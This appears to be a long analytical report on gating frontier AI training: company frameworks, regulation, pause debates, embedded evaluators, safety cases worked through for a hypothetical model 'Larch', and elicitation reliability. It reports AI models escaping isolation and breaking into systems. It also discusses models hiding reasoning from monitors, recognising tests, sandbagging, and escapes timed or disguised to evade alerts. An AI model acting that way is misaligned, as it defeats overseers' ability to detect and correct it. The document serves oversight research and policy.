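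OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection: the model's own alignment, isolation, automatic blocking of dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. Their importance changes with the stage. During research, OpenAI does not trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a network barrier around the whole computer cluster. OpenAI tightened these rules after its models broke out of their isolation in July.

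日本時事新聞 gives OpenAI's reasons for the strict research rules. The research models haven't finished their safety training, and nobody looks at most of their actions individually. Researchers also run them in larger groups than customers would, such as 10,000 agents working together on one mathematical problem. A system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment.

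The next gate comes before staff use the model for practical work, which gives it access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Testers check the model's alignment and its "monitorability", which is how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour. A model that cheats is easier to monitor if it states its intention in its step-by-step reasoning. Some tests look for a particular failure, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of real work done with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI also installs the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have.

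Before general release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, including automated attacks, and publishes the results. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. The company reviews the alerts that its monitors raised during internal use. These alerts are probably the most valuable evidence at this gate, because they come from long, practical tasks rather than designed tests. As with any staged exposure, the weakness is that staff must use the model before this evidence exists.

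A review between stages doesn't control what happens during a stage, and a model can gain dangerous abilities partway through an RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, therefore called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced much of the earlier structure. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and grades itself on them. Every three to six months, it also publishes Risk Reports that explain what its models can do, how they might cause harm and why the remaining risk is tolerable. These reports get outside review in some circumstances. A Risk Report is therefore more like a reviewed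 argument than a threshold that triggers a fixed consequence.

Anthropic made its pause commitment conditional. Time magazine reported that the company would delay development only if its leaders believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

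Google DeepMind's framework defines thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for misuse, AI research and, since 2025, harmful manipulation. It sets an "alert threshold" below each one, so that a model triggers a response before anyone has confirmed that it has the dangerous ability. The September 2025 version requires a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends this requirement to large-scale internal use.

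| | OpenAI | Anthropic since version 3.0 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High or Critical ability in three areas | Regular reporting date or a much more capable model | Alert threshold or Critical Capability Level |
| Timing of tests | During development and before deployment | Risk Reports every three to six months, with assessments of major new models | At intervals meant to catch the alert threshold before the critical level |
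| Criterion | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | A written argument that the risk is tolerable | A safety case that the risk is acceptable |
| Inconclusive results | Has treated the threshold as crossed when unable to rule it out | Explained and weighed in the Risk Report | Response begins at the alert threshold |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal safety and governance councils |
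| Who can overrule | The board, through its safety committee | The board | Google's senior management |
| Consequence of failure | No release at High; development halts at Critical until standards exist | Delay if Anthropic leads and the risk of catastrophe is significant | No external launch until the safety case is adequate |

Of the three companies, OpenAI has the clearest written rule for halting. Anthropic's Risk Reports arguably give outsiders more to examine, because Anthropic must justify an overall conclusion in them instead of stating whether a model crosses a threshold. At all three companies, the people who decide and the people who can overrule them belong to the organisation that wants to use the model.

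Each company can also amend its rules. OpenAI (2025) calls its Preparedness Framework a "living document". Some revision is sensible, since a threshold written in 2023 may describe the wrong danger in 2026. But a developer can also get past a gate by changing its condition shortly beforehand instead of meeting it. A published framework should at least list the date of every change and the models under review at the time.

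### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

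That chapter contains a true gating rule. A developer must define risk tiers in advance, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and decide, with a safety margin, whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It may proceed with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and reassess the risks before going on. The rule can therefore delay a training run as well as a launch.

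Under the Code, each developer writes its own criteria for "acceptable". This makes the rule flexible enough for different models, but two companies could reach opposite decisions on the same test results and both comply. As an outside check, the EU's AI Office receives a report on each model and can challenge a weak justification. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

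OpenAI has turned the rule into a procedure. If the remaining risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it records the reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. For Larch, the approval might depend on customers being unable to fine-tune the model, so it would lapse if the product team later offered fine-tuning.

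California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies most fully to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. Unlike a voluntary policy, the law makes a developer liable for breaking its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a developer with a weak framework can comply by following it.

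New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. The amended law relies on disclosure and is closer to California's, though it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois lawmakers went further on verification by including independent audits. An auditor could establish whether Larch's developer ran the promised tests, whether the right people saw the results and whether anyone changed the pass mark afterwards, but these findings would not show that the pass mark was safe. Auditing is most useful when the framework contains claims an outsider can check, such as "we tested the final version", and much less useful when the developer promises only to make a holistic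 judgement.

Enforcement has begun to reach the courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations.

### Should one company pause alone?

The main reason Anthropic gave for weakening its commitment to pause was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence over research and policy. Anthropic also said that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, because tests could no longer show that a model was safely below a threshold but didn't establish that the model had crossed it either. Finally, it said that one company might be unable to provide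 some safeguards at the highest levels without government help, such as protecting weights from the best-equipped states.

The argument about competition depends on whether the rival would pause too, as an invented example shows. In it, only the first developer to build a very powerful system creates a risk of catastrophe. That risk is 4% if the careful developer wins and 10% if its rival does, and each is equally likely to win, so the overall risk is 7%. If only the careful developer pauses, the risk from its own system falls to 1%, but the rival's chance of winning rises to 90%, and the overall risk rises to 9.1%. If both pause, the risk from the rival's system falls to 5%, and their chances of winning stay equal, the overall risk is 3%.

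The conclusion changes if each developer's system is a separate hazard, because either could escape or be stolen. With the same risks for each system, and assuming they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14% without a pause and about 11% if the careful developer alone pauses and makes its system safer. Unilateral pauses therefore look bad when most of the danger comes from who wins the race, and better when it comes from the number of poorly protected systems. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 are the second kind of danger, since they did not require anyone to win a race.

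Critics also objected that the change weakened the idea of a commitment, because competition was already intense in 2023 and a promise to pause is only useful if a company keeps it when pausing would set the company back. Chris Painter of METR told Time that the decision showed that methods of assessing risk were falling behind the models. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

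Another problem with the lead condition is that a company rarely knows how far ahead it is. If three developers are within months of each other, each can honestly say that it lacks a significant lead, and none has to stop. The condition therefore fails in a close race, when pausing would set a developer back the most and rushing would be most dangerous.

OpenAI's rules have contained a related exception since 2025. According to The Decoder, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. If anyone can already download a dangerous model, blocking the same ability in Larch prevents little harm. But if several developers reason this way, each can point to another's release, and the least cautious one sets the standard for all. Larch could also add to the risk by being easier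 to use or more widely available than the rival's model, even if both scored the same in tests.

Both companies have nonetheless slowed down on their own. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any security incidents. Companies can evidently pause for a few weeks without an agreement, but these pauses are weak evidence about what a company would do if the repairs took a year.

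### The proposal for common limits

OpenAI's leaders now want an arrangement in which no company has to stop development alone. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain capability limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone". He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it might begin.

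Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their first principle is to limit how far superintelligent AI exceeds human ability, because even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Their second principle is to require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive threshold.

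The second principle is a safety gate that puts the burden of proof on the developer. It would apply to every company, so caution would no longer be a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because it has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. This is a sensible place to start, since most of the later safeguards depend on somebody noticing misbehaviour. The threshold would also need a test that a model couldn't pass simply by learning to write harmless-looking reasoning.

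The proposal is far from a working rule. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will require some judgement, and it left open how anyone would enforce them and what governments would do. Its preferred measure, perplexity, would be hard to police. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published values come from the company's own code, so outsiders, including competitors who suspect cheating, can't verify them.

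Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a different proposal only hours before OpenAI's. He asked Congress for binding rules, including compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators inside the laboratories. La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* says he suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a particularly advanced new model to improve the next generation. An inspector can check a waiting period much more easily than a capability limit, by comparing dates and access records. But waiting doesn't show that a model is safe, so the period would need to be extended when tests are unfinished or go badly. Otherwise, developers would plan around it.

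The two companies disagree mostly about who would enforce a common rule. Companies can agree faster than legislatures, and they know which measurements are feasible. Altman argued as early as September that they should not wait for a law, and 李's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* cites reports of talks between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about a standards body. But a voluntary body can't bind a developer that stays outside it, and the other developers would cite that one as their reason to abandon a pause. On this point Amodei has the stronger case, at least within one country, since neither a US law nor an agreement among US companies would bind a Chinese developer.

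### What outside evaluators may see, and for how long

Any shared gate would need outsiders who can check the evidence. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic had promised to do so. OpenAI signed the first agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that OpenAI also linked them to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

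*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models might secretly work against their developer. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Together, these claims would form a large part of an argument for letting a model pass an internal gate. Each needs different evidence, from training data to records of staff use.

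METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. It can sample checkpoints, read records of what the model did in training and choose what to investigate within the run. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that remain internal. A planned second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

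Six weeks is longer than many outside testers have had. It amounts to 30 working days, and the EU Code gives at least 20 as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. The Decoder mentions reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Whether six weeks is enough depends on when testing begins. If the evaluators start after the launch date is fixed, every problem they find in the last week leads to a dispute over whether to delay the launch.

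OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the final report, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which would at least let readers see where evidence is missing.

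Critics consider this much less than employee-level access. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with doubts about a gate decision might prefer to stay silent. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

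Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, saw outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access while he worked at OpenAI, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. The three may have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their main point.

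thezvi identifies a more basic gap, which is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator might find that a model is well behaved without learning that managers had overruled the Safety Advisory Group or moved a threshold. Checking this would require the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, the group's advice, the leaders' decision and the date of each. Access to those records would cost OpenAI little in trade secrets compared with checkpoints and training data, which it has already agreed to share.

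## Safety cases as a condition for training

A developer that may continue training only with "sufficient" safeguards has to show that they are sufficient. No single score can show this, because the risk depends on Larch's sandbox, its monitors and its own tendencies, and how much a weakness in one matters depends on the other two. The gate can instead require a safety case, a written argument that the next stretch of training is safe enough. Reviewers can then accept or reject that argument.

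### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Other industries followed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly assured safety by following design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole.

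A safety case starts with a claim about an outcome, such as "Larch will not reach outside systems during the next ten days". "We tested Larch with the best available methods" is not enough, because it only describes what the developer did. The evidence consists of test results, logs and expert reports. The argument explains why that evidence is enough to support the claim. The assumptions are the conditions under which the argument holds, for example that nobody gives Larch new tools. Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The burden of proof is therefore on those who say the system is safe, as Thiokol's engineers expected it to be before the Challenger launch.

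Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. They define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in 10 million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without such an event to rule this out by observation alone. The safety case therefore has to rely on reasoning, in this case that the model lacks the abilities a catastrophe would require. The evidence includes capability tests, outside red-teaming and forecasts of how far later improvements could take the model. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their sketch would be good enough for a real safety case.

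Researchers call this an inability argument. It probably won't work for Larch, which may already be skilled at hacking halfway through its RL run. The developer has to argue that Larch won't use that ability, or that the safeguards would stop Larch if it tried.

### A case for ten more days of training

Suppose the run has reached day 40 and the developer wants to continue to day 50. Larch works in sandboxes with a command line and no internet connection. The main claim is that Larch has less than a 0.5% chance of reaching an outside system unnoticed during those ten days. Five smaller claims support it. All the figures are invented.

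| Claim | Result that supports it | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: Larch rarely tries to get past its restrictions | No attempts in 2,000 realistic tasks with an unauthorised route in view | A confirmed attempt in the training logs, or signs that Larch recognises more than 10% of the tests |
| Containment: Larch cannot get out of its sandbox | No escapes in 60 red-team campaigns that used the latest checkpoint as an attacker | One confirmed escape |
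| Monitoring: the monitors notice serious attempts | Alerts for 196 of 200 staged attempts | A type of attempt that the monitors usually miss |
| Response: the run stops before a detected attempt does harm | A pause within five minutes in all 20 unannounced drills | One urgent alert that nobody answers while the run continues |
| Validity: these results will still apply on day 50 | Slow, steady gains in hacking ability over the previous ten days | A hacking score above the level the red team prepared for |

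The alignment claim adds little to the safety case. After 2,000 trials without an attempt, the 95% upper limit on the rate of attempts is 0.15%. At that limit, Larch would make about 1,500 attempts if it worked through a million tasks in ten days, so the developer should assume that Larch will try.

The argument then depends on containment and monitoring. Sixty campaigns without an escape give an upper limit of 4.9% on the chance that a serious escape attempt succeeds, and four missed alerts in 200 give an upper limit of 4.5% on the chance that the monitors miss one. If the failures are independent, multiplying these limits gives a chance of about 0.2% that an attempt succeeds unnoticed, which is within the permitted risk. Further attempts add almost no risk, because the run pauses at the first one the monitors catch.

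But a model that can escape may also be able to avoid triggering an alert. If escapes and missed alerts always coincide, the chance of an undetected escape rises to as much as 4.5%, nine times the limit. The safety case therefore depends on the two being independent, which none of the tests in the table checked. A reviewer should ask for a combined test, in which the red team tries to escape while the monitors are running. Supporting the 0.5% limit directly would take about 600 such campaigns without an undetected escape, which is probably practical only if AI models do most of the attacking.

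The main advantage of requiring an argument is that someone has to consider how the containment and monitoring results combine. With a separate pass mark for each, Larch would have passed without anyone asking that question.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, days after pausing the training of its most capable models, OpenAI published initial guidelines for the safety documentation it wants before any frontier RL run continues. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation, because each level of ability brings new and unexpected complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines therefore list what a good case should include, and a developer could follow them all and still have a weak argument.

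For alignment, OpenAI wants developers to check the training process as well as the resulting model. People and AI agents should review the training tasks and remove those that reward cheating, and developers should adjust the graders to penalise it, according to The Indian Express. Automated graders should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalises suspicious reasoning, training may teach the model to hide it, which would deprive monitors of one of their best sources of evidence.

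OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set blocking thresholds. In the Larch example, the threshold is 10% of tests. Above that level, good behaviour in tests is no longer good evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, so the developer can't use it to justify continuing the run. Like a held-out test, the measure is useful only if the developer keeps it out of training. Otherwise, the model could learn not to mention its suspicions.

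The checkpoints that test containment should attack the sandboxes, the surrounding research systems and every service the model could touch during training, including stores of saved web pages. For monitoring, OpenAI recommends a live system with high recall, one that catches a large share of real misbehaviour even if it raises more false alarms. Developers should store records of the agents' actions where nobody can later alter them, so that a model can't hide what it did and an employee can't change the records by mistake.

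Urgent alerts go to a person on call, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges one in time. Under OpenAI's rule from August, teams were instead expected to pause an activity themselves if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An automatic pause is safer when people are asleep or reluctant to stop an expensive run. But someone can acknowledge an alert and then investigate for hours while the run continues, so a developer needs both rules.

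This kind of monitoring takes a lot of computing power. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's system inspects a model's activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text, and passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the system added 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

### Who can reject the case

Several senior managers should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers would include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Under a majority vote, two people who want the run to continue could outvote a head of safety who has found a serious gap. A veto prevents this, but it also means that more safe runs will be held up. The managers responsible for a run should also be accountable for its safety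 case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists other elements of the guidelines, among them dissents or "pre-mortems", audits, provision for pausing and the ability to return to an earlier version. In a pre-mortem, the writer supposes that the run has already gone badly wrong and explains how it happened. For Larch, the dissent might describe a checkpoint that finds a flaw in a shared service on day 46 and uses it so slowly that the monitors take the traffic for routine maintenance. Someone other than the author of the case should write it, because an author who has spent weeks closing every gap is badly placed to find the one that remains.

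The team also needs a pause plan before the run continues. The plan should list the findings that would invalidate the safety case and name the people who can order a pause. Otherwise, the team may spend the first day after a bad result debating whether it invalidates the case.

thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that power over the decision doesn't sit at a single level of management. He also wants a developer to record an incident as soon as a model tries to do something forbidden, even if a barrier stops it. The Larch case shows why. A blocked escape leaves the containment claim standing but defeats the alignment claim, and a developer who counts only successful escapes would miss the second half of that. His view of the whole list is that it would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

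### Anthropic's attempts to write one

A safety case is hardest to write for a model that might deliberately undermine the evidence. In 2024, Anthropic published three hypothetical safety case sketches for such a model. Its developers can't rule out that it could sabotage the company's work, hide its abilities or motives until release, or corrupt the systems that oversee it. Relying on the usual tests becomes circular, since the model may be able to manipulate them too.

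The first sketch relies on monitoring the model's internal activity. Researchers break this activity into "features", patterns that correspond roughly to concepts such as deception or a harmful plan. Monitors end a session if one of the most worrying features becomes active. To check that the monitors work, the researchers build "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave in various ways. Some of the worrying features should become active whenever one of these models misbehaves and stay inactive in harmless situations.

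A second experiment tests for hidden abilities. Researchers alter features of the model's internal activity so that it represents its situation as either a test or unobserved use, then give it the same exercises in both conditions. A higher score in the second condition would suggest that the model underperforms when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic would keep the features they alter out of training entirely, and advises the same for nearly every other measurement a safety case will need.

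The sketch's clear defeat conditions are a strength. If one model organism misbehaves without activating any of the worrying features, the monitoring claim fails. But a good result covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers thought to build into the model organisms, and a naturally deceptive model could work differently. Anthropic concluded that none of its three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage, and it left out probabilities because the evidence for them didn't exist yet.

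Anthropic made its first complete attempt in 2025. A team that included the alignment researcher Sam Bowman wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe, and judged that risk very low but not negligible. An internal review team and METR both accepted this estimate but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it. The team also revised its account of how sabotage might happen as a result of the work.

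It is a warning sign if reviewers at a gate agree with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. The reviewers may have accepted a low estimate because they thought the model was too weak to do much harm, and that reason wouldn't hold for a stronger model. The report also came out in October, five months after the model's release, so it couldn't have worked as a gate. A safety case for an RL run has to be ready in days or weeks, while the model is still changing.

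### Departures from established practice

Feakins and colleagues, who work on the safety of critical systems, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" while leaving out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the case when they start designing a system, use it to decide what to build, and maintain it until they retire the system. Many AI researchers instead plan to write the case at the end, when they can only argue that testers found nothing bad enough to prevent release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

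They also object to a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They criticise a published template that supports a claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly with test results, without an argument connecting the two. The Larch table would have the same fault on its own. Sixty campaigns without an escape support the containment claim only if the red team was at least as skilled as Larch will be on day 50, so the safety case needs an argument that it was.

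OpenAI's guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, because they apply before a run continues and include checks on the training tasks. They don't address the complaint about splitting, because they cover RL training but not internal or external deployment. In OpenAI's defence, the developer has to make the gate decision on day 40, when no evidence about deployment exists. The developer can still keep one safety case for the model's whole life and approve it in stages. If Larch learned during training to hide its reasoning, the reviewers of its release would then see that in the same document, under a claim they also rely on.

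The comparison with engines is also limited, because engineers can calculate the stress on a turbine blade from its shape and material, whereas nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its design in this way. Safety cases for AI will have to rely more on tests than those in aviation do, however early the developer starts.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The people who write a safety case usually work for an organisation that wants approval to proceed. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that exists to approve a decision already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed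 it.

AI companies work under similar pressure. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, wrote after leaving that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. He wants AI laboratories to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

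The written dissent, the vetoes and the presumption that a system is unsafe all help counter an author's bias. Defeat conditions probably help most. If the developer wrote on day 39 that a single escape would defeat the containment claim, it is much harder to explain one away on day 44. These remedies are weaker if everyone who applies them depends on the success of the same run. The head of research, who is accountable for Larch's progress, holds one of the vetoes and is unlikely to be the first to use one. Including safety in performance reviews may help, but it could also discourage managers from recording a problem that would count against them. At least one reviewer should therefore come from outside the company, as on a drug trial's monitoring board.

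There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as the criticism that safety cases can create false confidence.

### Whether companies will ever meet the standard

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives soon. Such a case would have to show that the risk of catastrophe is very low. Nobody yet knows how to show this for a model that may be deceiving its testers, and a company that admitted this would have to stop, perhaps for years, while its competitors continued.

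Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt also thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is a good reply about method, but it doesn't address his prediction about what companies will do.

So far the prediction looks right. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and Anthropic could not make even a hypothetical one work completely. In November 2026 OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This shows that a company will accept some delay for them, but a safety case can delay a training run without showing that the risk is very low.

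A weaker case can still be useful at a gate if the developer is honest about its weakness. Larch's developer can't show that the risk of an unnoticed escape is below 0.5%, but it can report that the risk could be as high as 4.5% and that the uncertainty comes mainly from one untested assumption. The managers can then order the combined test, shorten the run or take personal responsibility for accepting the risk. Requiring near-certainty that developers can't provide would stop all frontier training or, more probably, lead reviewers to approve poor arguments.

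Each company still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The British government's AI Security Institute noted in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. It offered to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to make that practice compulsory.

### Revising the case during the run

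A safety case for a training run starts to go out of date as soon as training continues, because the model changes. Reviewers should check each new result against the claim it affects, then ask whether the main claim still follows.

If ten more containment campaigns end on day 43 without an escape, they show that the containment claim still holds for the newer checkpoint. But they don't justify extending the run to day 60 or giving Larch new tools, because the approval covered neither.

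On day 44, an automated attacker escapes through a software package cache. This disproves the containment claim, so the run pauses. The developer closes the gap, retests the sandbox, and records the escape and the repair in the next version of the safety case. The developer must also find out where the affected checkpoint's output went. According to IT之家, OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its effects.

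After the run resumes, Larch shows signs of recognising 12% of its tests, above the 10% threshold. This doesn't affect the developer's assumption that Larch would try to escape, but it does affect the check on the monitors, which relied on 200 staged attempts. If Larch can tell a staged attempt from a real opportunity, it may behave more carefully when the opportunity is real, and the 4.5% limit no longer holds. The run should pause again because the finding weakens two claims.

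A safety case for a model that changes gradually needs a condition under which it expires. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes margins for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds those margins, the developer has to write a new case. During an RL run, the margin should be a score as well as a date, because abilities can rise faster than planned. If on day 47 Larch's hacking score passes the level the red team prepared for, the approval ends that day.

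A safety case for a large training run may rest partly on results from smaller runs, like those OpenAI carried out in August 2026. The safety case then needs a defeat condition for the claim that the larger model will behave the same way. For example, the developer could forecast the test results of the large run's first checkpoints and pause if the actual results fall outside the forecast.

Some defeat conditions will turn out to be badly chosen. If a result meets a condition that the developer wants to change, the run should stay paused while reviewers who didn't propose the change decide whether the condition was wrong.

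## Experiments on how reliable the tests are

The safety case for Larch rested on test results, which depend partly on how the testers worked. Researchers can measure this effect by testing the same model again with, for example, more computing power or a different rule for scoring cheats, and seeing how much the result changes.

### How much a low score can hide

A developer that approves a model because it scored below a capability threshold assumes that its testers brought out most of what the model can do. An older result shows that this assumption can be wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with a simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). With the best public scaffold it solved 62.2%, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). The best scaffolds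 often include knowledge of the particular test, so some of that gain might not carry over to other work. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR experiment in which, on certain tasks, better elicitation made a much larger difference than a newer version of the model.

The most careful study of more recent models, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 the same five tests with the same scaffold, and let them process far more tokens than usual. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit new answers within an attempt. In half of the attempts, it learned whether each answer was correct.

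| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

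The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, a typical budget evidently captures nearly everything on some tests and misses a lot on others. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed hacking tests, which matter most for Larch. On a set of 71 exercises, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens.

They measure this remaining growth as the gain in score from half the budget to the full budget, divided by log₁₀ 2. Suppose Larch solves 30% of its hacking exercises with 5 million tokens and 36% with 10 million. The slope is 6/0.301, or about 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens. If that slope held, an attacker with 100 million tokens could reach 56%, close to the 60% that experts considered dangerous in the earlier example. Nobody knows whether the slope would hold that far, but the developer would be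 wrong to conclude from the 36% score that Larch is safely below the threshold.

Too little elicitation therefore leads developers to proceed when they should not. This problem probably grows over time, because newer models generally got more out of the large budgets, solving harder problems and solving them more consistently. A developer that keeps last year's budget to compare models fairly will miss part of the improvement.

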